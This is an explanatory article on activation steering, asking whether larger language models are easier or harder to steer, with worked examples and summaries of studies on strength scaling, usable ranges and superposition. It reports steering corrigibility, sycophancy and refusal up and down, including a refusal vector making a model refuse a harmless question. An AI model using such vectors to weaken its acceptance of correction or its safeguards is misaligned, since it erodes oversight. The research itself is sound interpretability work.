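# Model size and activation steering: are larger language models easier or harder to steer?

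## What is activation steering, and what changes when a model gets larger?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or prompt. The experimenter chooses a vector whose direction is associated with some behaviour, such as flattering the user or refusing a request. Two 2023 papers made the method widely known, and they tested it on models with roughly 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The largest open models now have hundreds of billions, and researchers disagree about whether larger models are easier or harder to steer. Both answers are plausible given how the models compute.

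### How a transformer computes

Nearly every model in the steering literature is a transformer. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. The length of the list is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth.

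Each layer has two parts. The attention part reads the vectors of the current token and of the tokens before it, and moves information between them. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output of the same width and adds it on, which gives the update rule in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024):

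h(next) = h + attention output + feed-forward output

The running vector h is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It does no processing of its own and serves as a channel between layers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) goes further and describes the stream as the only channel through which the parts of the model communicate across layers and positions. Steering depends on this channel because a change to the stream at one layer carries into every later layer and, through attention, affects the tokens that follow.

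Each part of the model normalises its own copy of the stream, bringing it to a standard scale, before using it. Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023 and that many steering experiments use, does this by dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). The stream itself keeps its full length, but a layer responds to the proportions of what is in the stream and hardly at all to its overall size. A vector of length 5 is therefore a large addition to a stream of length 10 but a negligible one to a stream of length 500. For this reason, careful papers report relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the stream at that layer.

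After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get one number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

### The steering equation

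Steering inserts one extra addition into this process:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, which has the same width as the stream, and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

The equation does not specify the layer or the tokens at which to add the vector. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) adds it to a single layer at the final token. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) adds it at every token after the user's prompt. Two papers can therefore report the same α when one adds the vector at a single token and the other adds it throughout the answer.

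### Where the vector comes from

The commonest recipe is the one that Panickssery and colleagues named contrastive activation addition, or CAA. (Later papers often cite it under Rimsky, the first author's earlier name.) It starts from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. The experimenter runs the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the positive answer at the end and once with the letter of the negative answer, and records the activation at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference over N such pairs:

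v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

The two texts in a pair differ by a single letter, so most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. The letter itself cancels only if the positive answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. A good vector takes a few hundred pairs. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used 900 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 204 for corrigibility (accepting correction or modification by the developers). Raj also rescales the vectors for different behaviours to a common length at each layer. Panickssery and colleagues rescale across behaviours too, so an α of 1 in a published result is not always one raw average difference. In Raj's control experiments, random vectors of the same length changed the behaviour far less, which is some evidence that the vector's direction causes the effect.

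When a property has no natural opposite, a variant called mean-centring takes the average activation on texts that have the property and subtracts the average activation on a sample of general training text.

A second source of v is a probe, a small classifier trained to tell from an activation whether a property is present. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and its weights form a direction that can serve as v. The direction that best separates two groups may differ from the one that joins their averages, so a probe and CAA can give different directions for the same behaviour. The best-known method of this kind, the inference-time intervention of Li and colleagues (2023), combines the two approaches. According to Panickssery and colleagues, it uses linear probes to find the attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention part) whose activations differ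 between true and false statements, and shifts those activations along the line between the true and false averages.

The third source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In work listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, researchers used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. To steer, the experimenter looks for a dictionary entry that is active on the relevant topic or behaviour and uses its direction as v. This needs no contrasting examples, but someone has to train a dictionary for the model and find the right entry.

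### A worked example

Suppose a model has a width of three, and an experimenter has collected two matched pairs of activations. The numbers are invented.

| | Positive | Negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3, 2, 1) | (2, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (1, 4, 3) | (0, 2, −1) | (1, 2, 4) |
| Average | (2, 3, 2) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 2) |

The two differences have the same first two entries and differ only in the third. Their average is the steering vector v = (1, 2, 2), which has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.

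*Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) gives a score that can be used to measure how much of the behaviour an activation contains. To compute it, we multiply the activation by v entry by entry, add up the results and divide by the squared length of v, which is 9 here. The average negative example scores 3/9, or 0.33, and the average positive example scores 12/9, or 1.33. These two scores always differ by exactly 1 because v is the difference between the two average activations.

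A new activation, h = (2, 1, −2), has a score of (2 + 2 − 4)/9 = 0. With α = 1 it becomes (3, 3, 0), which scores 1. With α = 2 it becomes (4, 5, 2), which scores 2. The positive examples score only 1 and 1.67, so α = 2 moves the activation into a region where none of the examples lie. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text their models wrote, and this kind of overshoot is one likely reason.

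The score rises by one for each unit of α, without limit, but the next layer receives a normalised copy of the activation. As α goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the length of the activation goes from 3 to 4.24 to 6.71. After division by length, the amount of v in the copy rises from 0 to 0.71 to 0.89, while the amount of the original h falls from 1 to 0.71 to 0.45. The second unit of α therefore adds much less v to the copy than the first, and leaves less than half of the original h. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and the added vector is usually small relative to the residual stream, but the same tradeoff applies.

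Marshall and colleagues point out that plain addition also moves every activation by the same amount wherever it started, so an activation that already scored 1 ends at 2. In their example with Llama 3 8B, adding a refusal vector at α = 1 made the model refuse a harmless question about changing careers, but the model refused a request to build a botnet with or without steering. The same α can therefore appear to have a large effect or none, depending on what the model would have done without it, and larger models often behave differently from smaller ones without steering.

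### The first steering papers

Before the subtraction method, Dathathri and colleagues (2020) used a separate classifier to push a model's activations towards an attribute, and Subramani and colleagues (2022) searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, running a new search for each vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that a single subtraction could produce a working steering vector. They ran GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the activations, and added it while the model continued the sentence "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote about how beautiful the other person was. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of completions with wedding words from about 2% to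 over 90%.

Topics are an easy target, though, and the researchers disclosed that they found their showcase examples by trying various prompt pairs until some worked. They also listed failures. Their results on toxic text were more modest. Steering cut the average toxicity score of OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, from 0.134 to 0.112, but made its text noticeably less fluent. In Llama 3 8B, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, with almost no loss of fluency. The reduction was more than three times as large in OPT, even though the two models are close in size.

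CAA uses hundreds of pairs of prompts instead of one. Panickssery and colleagues tested it on seven behaviours in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B. In the 13B model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = −1. Sycophancy barely changed. It fell from 0.63 without steering to 0.56 at α = −1, but it also fell to 0.60 at α = 1, when it should have risen. Scores on a broad test of knowledge were between 0.57 and 0.65 with the vectors, compared with 0.63 without them. The paper has no results for the 70B model, so it only compares 7B with 13B.

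### Steering by prompt is a different thing

People also steer models with instructions, and some papers call a model "steerable" if it follows them well. Developers deliberately train models to interpret prompts, which enter as tokens. Activation steering instead adds a vector partway through the computation, in a form the model was not trained to handle. The experimenter can adjust the vector's strength continuously, which is not possible with a word in a prompt. But activation steering requires access to the model's activations, which companies that offer a model only through an online interface generally do not give.

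Panickssery and colleagues compared prompting with steering in Llama 2 13B Chat. For myopic reward, a preference for a smaller benefit now over a larger one later, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) raised the score from 0.49 to 0.81. Steering alone raised it to 0.66, and the two together raised it to 0.94. For corrigibility, the score reached 0.79 with the prompt and 0.83 with steering. Each method did better on one behavior, and their effects partly add up, so they probably work somewhat differently. A finding that larger models follow prompts better would therefore not show whether they also respond more to an added vector.

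### What "larger" means

A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters. As a rule of thumb, a transformer of the usual proportions has about 12 × depth × width² parameters, because each layer consists mostly of matrices whose sides are the width or a few times the width. A developer could get ten times the parameters by making the model ten times deeper or a little over three times wider, but in practice developers do some of both.

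*Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the shapes of the three Llama 2 models in the table. The shape of the largest Llama 3.1 model comes from *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026); that of Qwen2.5 7B from Raj's paper; and those of GPT-2-XL and two Falcon models from *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Depth (layers) | Width |
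|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 | 40 | 5,120 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 | 80 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 126 | 16,384 |
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 | 48 | 1,600 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 28 | 3,584 |
| Falcon-7B | 7 | 32 | 4,544 |
| Falcon2-11B | 11 | 60 | 4,096 |

From Llama 2 7B to 70B, depth grows 2.5 times, width doubles and the parameter count grows tenfold, as the rule of thumb predicts (2.5 × 2² = 10). Because these all change together, if steering works better in the 70B model, we can't tell whether the extra width helped, the extra depth did no harm, or something else that comes with more parameters was responsible.

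Layer counts also rise unevenly with model size. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) lists 16 layers for Llama 3.2 1B, 28 for the 3B model, 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 80 for the 70B model, so going from 3B to 8B adds only four layers, while going from 8B to 70B adds 48. Across model families, depth and width don't always increase together. GPT-2-XL is deeper than Llama 2 13B but less than a third as wide, and Falcon2-11B has nearly twice as many layers as Falcon-7B but a slightly narrower residual stream. These models also differ in training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of depth. A clean test would need models that share their data and training and differ in only one dimension.

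Even models in the same family differ in training as well as size. Touvron and colleagues trained every Llama 2 model on the same 2 trillion tokens of text, or nearly 290 tokens per parameter for the 7B model and under 30 for the 70B model. In the first Llama generation, training used 1 trillion tokens for the two smaller models and 1.4 trillion for the two larger ones. The 70B Llama 2 model also has a different attention design from the 7B and 13B models and was trained at half their learning rate.

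The chat models differ more because of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one step of Llama 2's post-training, the developers used only the 70B model to sample many answers to each prompt, kept the answer that a reward model scored highest, and trained both the 70B model and the smaller models on these answers. In the reinforcement learning that followed, they penalized the 34B and 70B models half as strongly as the 7B and 13B models for drifting away from the starting model. Most steering experiments try to change behaviours that post-training shapes, such as refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility.

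Capability also rises with size, though not smoothly. Chen and colleagues gave the three Llama 2 base models multiple-choice tests. On one set of mathematical word problems, the 7B model got 28.7% right, the 13B model 30.2% and the 70B model 48.3%. On factual knowledge, the three scored almost the same, at 57.9%, 57.9% and 58.7%. The original CAA paper covers only the 7B and 13B models, which differ little on these tests.

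Extra width may make a model easier to steer, while extra depth may make it harder. Models seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly (superposition). A wider stream has room for more directions, so they should overlap less. A larger model might then have a cleaner direction for a behaviour such as refusal, and a push along it would disturb other features less. In a deeper model, more layers process the stream after the push. The best layer for CAA in Llama 2 7B was the 13th of 32, which leaves 19 later layers, while the same relative position in the 70B model leaves about 47. Each later layer adds its own output, which can dilute the push, and some may undo it. Elhage and colleagues write that information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, which should help the push last, but they also saw hints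 that some neurons and attention heads delete information. Developers add width and depth together, so a larger model is subject to both effects, and its width and depth alone aren't enough to tell which effect is stronger.

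## How can steering be compared fairly between a small model and a large one?

Width and depth may have opposite effects on steering, so only experiments can show what happens as models grow. But two groups could test the same pair of models carefully and still disagree, because "easier to steer" has at least five meanings. It can mean that a model's behaviour changes more at a fixed steering strength, that the largest change at any strength is greater, that steering works for more behaviours, that it stays usable over a wider range of strengths, or that it does less damage to the model's other abilities. The results in this table are invented.

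| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in sycophantic answers at relative strength 0.1 | 20 points | 10 points |
| Largest rise at any strength with coherent text | 25 points | 40 points |
| Behaviours that steering can change, out of 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Relative strengths that leave the text coherent | up to 0.15 | up to 0.5 |
| Loss on a knowledge test at the largest rise | 2 points | 6 points |

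Here the large model responds less to a given steering strength but tolerates much higher strengths. An experimenter who tried only a strength of 0.1 would conclude that size makes steering harder, while one who searched for the best strength would conclude that it makes steering easier. The last row is also a little unfair to the large model, because its 6-point loss comes with a much larger change in behaviour. At a 25-point rise, the most the small model can reach, the large model might lose only 1 point.

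The effects of width and depth should also show up in different rows. If features overlap less in a wider model, steering should do less damage. If later layers dilute the push, the change at a fixed strength should shrink. The experimenter can compensate by increasing α, so dilution alone needn't reduce the largest possible change.

### Putting strength on a common scale

Residual stream vectors vary in length between models and between layers, so the same steering coefficient α can have a stronger relative effect in one place than in another. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, these vectors get longer with depth, and large coefficients hurt accuracy particularly at early layers.

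Raj defines relative strength as

η = |α| · m / r

where r is the average length of the unsteered residual stream at the chosen layer, and m is the average length of the steering vectors for the different behaviours at that layer. Since Raj rescales every vector to length m, the top of the fraction is exactly the length of what the experimenter adds.

Suppose two models both have steering vectors of length 5, but the residual stream has length 50 in the small model and 200 in the large one. At α = 2, η is 2 × 5/50 = 0.2 in the small model and 2 × 5/200 = 0.05 in the large one, so the large model needs α = 8 to reach the same η. If the large model's steering vectors had length 20 instead, α = 2 would give η = 0.2 in both models. We therefore need to know the lengths of both the steering vectors and the residual stream in each model.

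The ratio of the steering vector's length to the stream's length varies between real models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured this ratio for the raw vector in five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 and did not steadily rise or fall with model size. An α of 1 could therefore be more than twice as strong in one model as in another. When the experimenter first rescales the vector to length 1, the α needed for the same η can differ even more. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) used α = 60 in a Qwen model whose stream had a length of about 430, which it equates with α = 7 in a version with a length of about 50, since both give η = 0.14. The paper attributes the longer stream to compressing the model's weights to four bits.

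Raj divides by an average length, so a token with an unusually short stream gets a larger push relative to its length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by scaling the added vector to each token's activation, and tries strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

A relative strength of 1 is very large. Each layer normalises the stream, so the effect of an added vector depends on how far it turns the stream, as *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) explains in a study of steering with single neurons. If the vector is at right angles to the stream, η = 1 makes it as long as the stream and turns the stream by 45 degrees, while η = 0.2 turns it by about 11 degrees and η = 0.05 by about 3.

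*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers emotions in a model that takes images as well as text, argues against using the stream's length as the unit. In the layers it steers, the stream has a length of 244 to 391, and the steering vectors have lengths of 33 to 59. A vector as long as the stream would be about seven times the average difference between emotional and neutral examples, and would probably produce broken text. This is a good reason not to start at η = 1, but researchers can still report η, which is about 0.14 when one raw vector is added in this model.

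Wu and colleagues raise a more serious problem. The same relative strength may not have the same functional effect in two models, because later layers may depend heavily on a direction in one model and hardly use it in the other. One of Raj's control experiments suggests a different way to match strengths. Raj measured how much each steering vector changed the model's next-token probabilities on 48 prompts about other behaviours, then scaled random vectors until they caused about the same disruption. The real vectors moved the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the random ones barely moved it. To compare model sizes, researchers could choose strengths that disturb unrelated predictions equally in the small and the large model, then measure how much the target behaviour changes in each.

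### What happens as the strength increases

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out mathematically how α should affect the output of a highly simplified model in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. Each concept is a separate group of words, each context belongs to one concept, and the model has learned the word probabilities in its training data perfectly. It represents each context as a vector, and one matrix turns that vector into a score for every word. The steering vector is the difference between the average vectors for positive and negative contexts, as in CAA, but no further layers process the context vector after steering.

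Each word z has a log-odds score M(z), which is its average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. It follows from these definitions that steering changes the word's probability p(z) to

p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / S

where S is the sum of p · e^(αM) over all words, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. A word becomes more likely as long as its score is above the current average score. But the average itself rises with α, because high-scoring words take up more and more of the probability. Most words in the target concept therefore become more likely, reach a peak and then decline. Only the words with the very highest score keep rising.

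For example, suppose we steer towards joy in a vocabulary of three words. "Joyful" has a score of 2 and a starting probability of 5%, "happy" has a score of 1 and starts at 15%, and "table" has a score of −1 and starts at 80%. At α = 1, 2 and 3, the probability of "joyful" is 34%, 69% and 87%, while that of "happy" is 38%, 28% and 13%. The combined probability of the two joy words rises from 20% to 73%, 97% and over 99%. By that combined measure, steering keeps working better as α increases, though at α = 3 the model mostly produces "joyful".

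The researchers prove that the target concept's probability always rises with α in this model, along an S-shaped curve. Words outside the concept peak at lower strengths than the words in it, so at some strengths the concept can be prominent while the output still has some variety. Other concepts can decline steadily, or lose nearly all their probability when α is very large, whether positive or negative.

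They also prove that steering makes the model worse at predicting text. The usual measure of this is cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the words that actually come next. For small α, it rises by approximately

½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of the scores over the words the model would normally produce, averaged over contexts. A small push costs very little, but doubling it makes the cost about four times as large. For a real transformer, they show that when α is extremely large the steering vector swamps everything else. The model then makes the same predictions whatever the prompt is, and cross-entropy stops rising.

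They tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, and on twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. At each strength they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and used another model to judge whether the concept was present. The S-shaped curve appeared in most cases. It was less reliable when they steered early layers, and some models produced strings of punctuation. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose on both sides of α = 0 in every model.

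The general pattern therefore holds across a nearly 900-fold range of sizes, although the largest model has only 8 billion parameters. The theorems don't relate the position of the peak to model size. Two models' curves can have the same shape but peak at different strengths, so the same α may fall before the peak in one model and after it in the other.

### The usable steering range

Finding where steering stops being useful requires deciding how much damage is acceptable. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) set a limit on incoherence. They steered three models towards many behaviours, such as empathy, brevity and strictness in refusing. For each behaviour, they looked for the widest range of strengths at which every sampled answer passed two checks. The answer's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is under the unsteered model, could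 rise by at most 20%, and at least 30% of its content had to be unique, which rules out endlessly repetitive text. They used relative strength, expressed as a fraction of the stream's average length.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest usable strength, depending on the behaviour | 0.008 to 0.06 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.02 to 0.1 |
| Behaviours that steering could change, out of 67 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
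| Tested pairs in which steering one behaviour changed another | 33% | 50% | 49% |

The two Gemma models have the same number of steerable behaviours. The larger one is easier to steer in that its usable range is wider, but harder in that it has more side effects. These two differences may be connected, because Ong and colleagues measured side effects over the whole usable range and so steered the larger model more strongly. Qwen2.5 7B is between them in size, but its usable range is roughly ten times wider than either of theirs. Differences between model families are much larger than the difference between these two sizes. For this reason, Ong and colleagues compare effect sizes only within a model.

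Coherent text can still be wrong, so Raj sets a limit on lost capability instead. The method, which Raj calls a behaviour-capability frontier, starts by dividing the questions for each behaviour into one set for making the steering vector, one for choosing the settings, and one for the final test. For sycophancy, the last two sets have 300 questions each.

Raj next chooses the layer, using the behaviour alone. Raj tries every layer at α = −1 and α = 1 and finds the one where the two results differ most. Raj then tests that layer and its neighbours, nine layers in all, at nine strengths from −2 to 2, and picks the layer with the largest combined gain from steering up and steering down.

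With the layer fixed, Raj measures the model's accuracy on tests of academic knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC-Challenge) and common sense (HellaSwag). Raj accepts a steering strength only if accuracy on the worst-affected test falls by no more than a chosen limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The limit applies to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so a strength can fail even when the measured loss is within the limit. Raj then picks the acceptable strength that changes the behaviour most, or leaves the model unsteered if no acceptable strength is useful.

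Raj then freezes the layer and strength and tests them on new questions. The setting passes if the behaviour still moves in the intended direction and all three capability tests stay within the limit. If it fails, Raj doesn't choose another.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases for each limit.

| Limit on lost accuracy | Cases with a nonzero strength | Kept the behaviour change | Stayed within the limit | Survived both tests |
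|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 or more | 43 or more | 43 (76.8%) |

Raj gives only the joint result for the 5-point limit, so all that follows is that at least 43 settings passed each test.

The behaviour change was highly repeatable. Across the 109 different nonzero settings, the rank correlation between the gains on the selection questions and on the new questions was 0.945, and the average gain was almost identical (0.125 and 0.124). Capability was the main problem, especially under the 1-point limit, where Raj found no acceptable steering in 32 of the 56 cases. The 37.5% figure excludes those cases; when they are included, only 9 of 56 (16%) ended with a setting that passed both tests. Raj acknowledges that some of these failures may reflect the cautious confidence limits and the number of test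 questions. A size comparison should therefore use the same questions for both models.

The limit also covers only what the three tests measure. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on 64 math word problems fell by 10.2 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and the damage tended to increase with relative strength.

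All four of Raj's models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of model size. The same procedure would work on a small and a large model from one family, and would show how much steering can change each model's behaviour for the same loss of capability.

### Errors that can look like an effect of size

The easiest mistake is to test every model at one fixed strength. Wu and colleagues steered the five Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris and Einstein, using the same raw strength and relative layer for each, and scored the probability of the first token of the target word. The effect grew with each increase in model size. They then switched to relative strength, scored the target against a control (Paris against Tokyo, for example), and chose the layer and strength on some concepts before testing them on others. With these changes, the average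 effects from the smallest model to the largest were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1, with no significant trend.

That result doesn't rule out an effect of model size. The estimated slope was 0.31 for each doubling of parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues calculate that they would need three to four times as many concepts or models to rule out a slope of about 0.31. With the better scoring method, they found no significant trend even when they used raw strength and a fixed layer, so the apparent growth came from a combination of choices. They add that raw strengths can just as easily create a false decline, which is relevant to an earlier study that found that CAA weakened with size in Llama 2.

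A fixed layer can produce such a decline. When Wu and colleagues steered two-thirds of the way through each model at a relative strength of 1, the shares of concepts that passed all their checks were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, from the smallest model to the largest. When they used a separate set of concepts to choose the layer and strength, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. The best layer was about 80% of the way through every model. In Raj's experiments, the best layer was between 35% and 52% of the way through the Llama and Mistral models but between 63% and 70% in Qwen2.5, so using the same relative depth for every model doesn't solve the problem.

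The comparison also depends on each model's baseline. A model that already gives the sycophantic answer 90% of the time can rise by only 10 points. If steering multiplies the odds of that answer by e, or about 2.7, a model that starts at 50% rises to 73%, while one that starts at 90% rises to 96%. The odds change by the same factor in both models, but the second model's gain in percentage points is only about a quarter as large. It helps to report the change in log-odds as well as in percentage points, and to steer in both directions.

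Multiple-choice results may not hold for open-ended answers. Raj gave the steered models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which were steered. Sycophancy changed as expected, averaging 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. Refusal fell from 2.62 without steering to 2.25 when steered down, but it also fell slightly, to 2.51, when steered up. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether it was steered up or down. A multiple-choice test would miss any difference between small and large models in how well steering carries over to free text.

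A judge that ignores coherence can count broken text as success. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the scores spiked early because the judge accepted words such as "cold" and "sad". A stricter prompt with examples removed much of the spike. Scores based on word probabilities have a similar weakness, because a rise in the probability of "Paris" doesn't show that the model can still write a sensible paragraph about Paris. The lowest nonzero strength in the main search by Wu and colleagues was 0.25, well above the highest strength at which either of Ong's Gemma models stayed coherent, though the two studies used different models. If small models break down at lower strengths than large ones, a lenient judge will make the small models look more steerable than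 they are.

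## Does a wider model contain more directions to steer along?

The argument that a wider model contains more directions to steer along is geometric. Researchers usually treat a feature, a property the model represents (such as "this text is in French"), as a direction in activation space. If two features lie at right angles, adding a vector along one leaves the amount of the other unchanged, so an experimenter could make a model refuse more without also making it switch languages. A wider residual stream can hold more such directions, and how many more depends on how exact the right angles have to be.

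### How many directions fit

A space of d dimensions holds at most d directions that are all at right angles to one another, so doubling a model's width only doubles that number. Far more directions fit if they can overlap slightly. The overlap of two directions is the dot product of their unit vectors, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide.

Two random directions barely overlap. The squares of a unit vector's d entries add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and a typical entry has a size of about 1/√d. If we rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first entry of the second vector, so its size is also about 1/√d. That is 0.016 at a width of 4,096, as in Llama 2 7B, and 0.011 at 8,192, as in Llama 2 70B.

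Much larger overlaps are rare. By a standard bound, the probability that two random directions overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). A set of n directions has about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs above the limit stays below 1 up to

n = e^(dε²/4)

and at least one set of that size must then have no such pair. For a tolerated overlap of 0.1, the formula gives about 28,000 directions at a width of 4,096 and nearly 800 million at 8,192. Doubling the width squares the number, which is what it means for the room to grow exponentially.

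The number of directions the formula guarantees depends on how much overlap we allow. At a width of 4,096, an allowed overlap of 0.05 guarantees only 13 directions, far fewer than the 4,096 that fit at exact right angles. The guaranteed number exceeds 4,096 only when the allowed overlap is above about 0.09, or roughly six times 1/√d.

### Interference from other features

Small overlaps add up because many features are active at once. Suppose 100 unrelated features are active in the same activation, each with a strength of 1. Each adds roughly plus or minus 1/√d to the amount of any other feature. The signs differ, so the contributions partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of their number:

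√(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16 and √(100/8,192) ≈ 0.11

This interference makes an absent feature look about 16% present in the narrower model and about 11% present in the wider one. Steering also causes interference, because a push of strength α along one direction shifts each unrelated feature by about α/√d. This may partly explain the collateral damage seen in some small models.

Llama 2 70B has ten times the parameters of the 7B model, but by this calculation its interference is only 30% lower. Llama 3.1 405B, with a width of 16,384, would have interference of 0.08. A wider model may also have more features active at the same time. With 200 active features instead of 100, interference at a width of 8,192 would rise back to 0.16, which cancels the benefit of the extra width.

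The calculation also assumes that the directions are unrelated. The directions for refusal and caution presumably overlap because the two concepts are related, and extra width alone would not separate them. Many of the side effects that an experimenter would notice probably come from this kind of overlap.

### What superposition looks like in a trained network

Random directions show what is possible, but the directions a model uses for its features depend on training. A network with three dimensions and six features to represent can store three perfectly and drop the rest, or store all six in overlapping directions. The second option, called superposition, works well when features are rarely active together, as in language, where a sentence covers only a few of the thousands of possible topics.

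Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied both options in a toy model adapted from earlier work at Anthropic. Each data point x is a list of n numbers, one per feature, most of which are zero. Feature i is present with probability pᵢ, and its strength is then a random number between 0 and 2. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is the width and is much smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the original:

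h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each row of the matrix W is the direction the network has learned for one feature. The loss is the squared difference between y and x. The researchers could change how strongly training shrinks or lengthens the rows of W, which let them control the amount of superposition without changing the data.

When superposition was weak, the network stored only the most common features. The loss depended on how often the missing features appeared, and it followed a power law in the width only if the feature frequencies also followed a power law. When superposition was strong, the network stored all the features, and the loss came from overlaps between their directions. Even if feature j is the only one present, the output for feature i picks up the overlap between the two. A typical overlap is 1/√m, where m is the width, so the squared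 error scales as 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halved the loss, whether the feature frequencies fell exponentially, as a power law or linearly.

When a space of width m contains many more directions than dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by about 1/√m or more. At most m(m+1)/2 directions can all have this minimum overlap with one another, which is 8.4 million for a width of 4,096 and 33.6 million for 8,192. In the toy model, the common features came close to this limit, and roughly m²/2 of them fitted. The rarer features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. The figure of 1/√d is therefore probably too optimistic for rare features, and steering towards an obscure concept should cause more interference than steering towards a common one.

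Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which produces the final token scores. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/width. When they fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/width^a, the exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. They also derived an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for Chinchilla, DeepMind's series of models for studying scaling.

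The overlap result is stronger evidence for steering than the loss exponent because it is a measurement of the directions themselves. Another theory that Liu and colleagues discuss also predicts a loss proportional to 1/width, though the researchers think it applies mainly to networks with excess capacity. Real models also get deeper as they get wider, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the part of the loss due to depth falls at a similar rate.

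Liu and colleagues measured overlap only between token directions in the output matrix, whereas steering vectors usually go into a middle layer. As models widen, the output directions for "Paris" and "Tokyo" could separate while the middle-layer directions for flattery and politeness overlap as much as before.

They also suggest that developers mostly add depth when they go from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters. If so, any benefit from width would level off among the largest models. The Llama models don't fit this very well, since Llama 3.1 405B is twice as wide as Llama 2 70B but only about 1.6 times as deep.

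### Rare features that only larger models learn

Less overlap would make the existing directions cleaner. Extra width could also give a model features that a smaller one lacks, and so new directions to steer along. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that this happens with rare skills.

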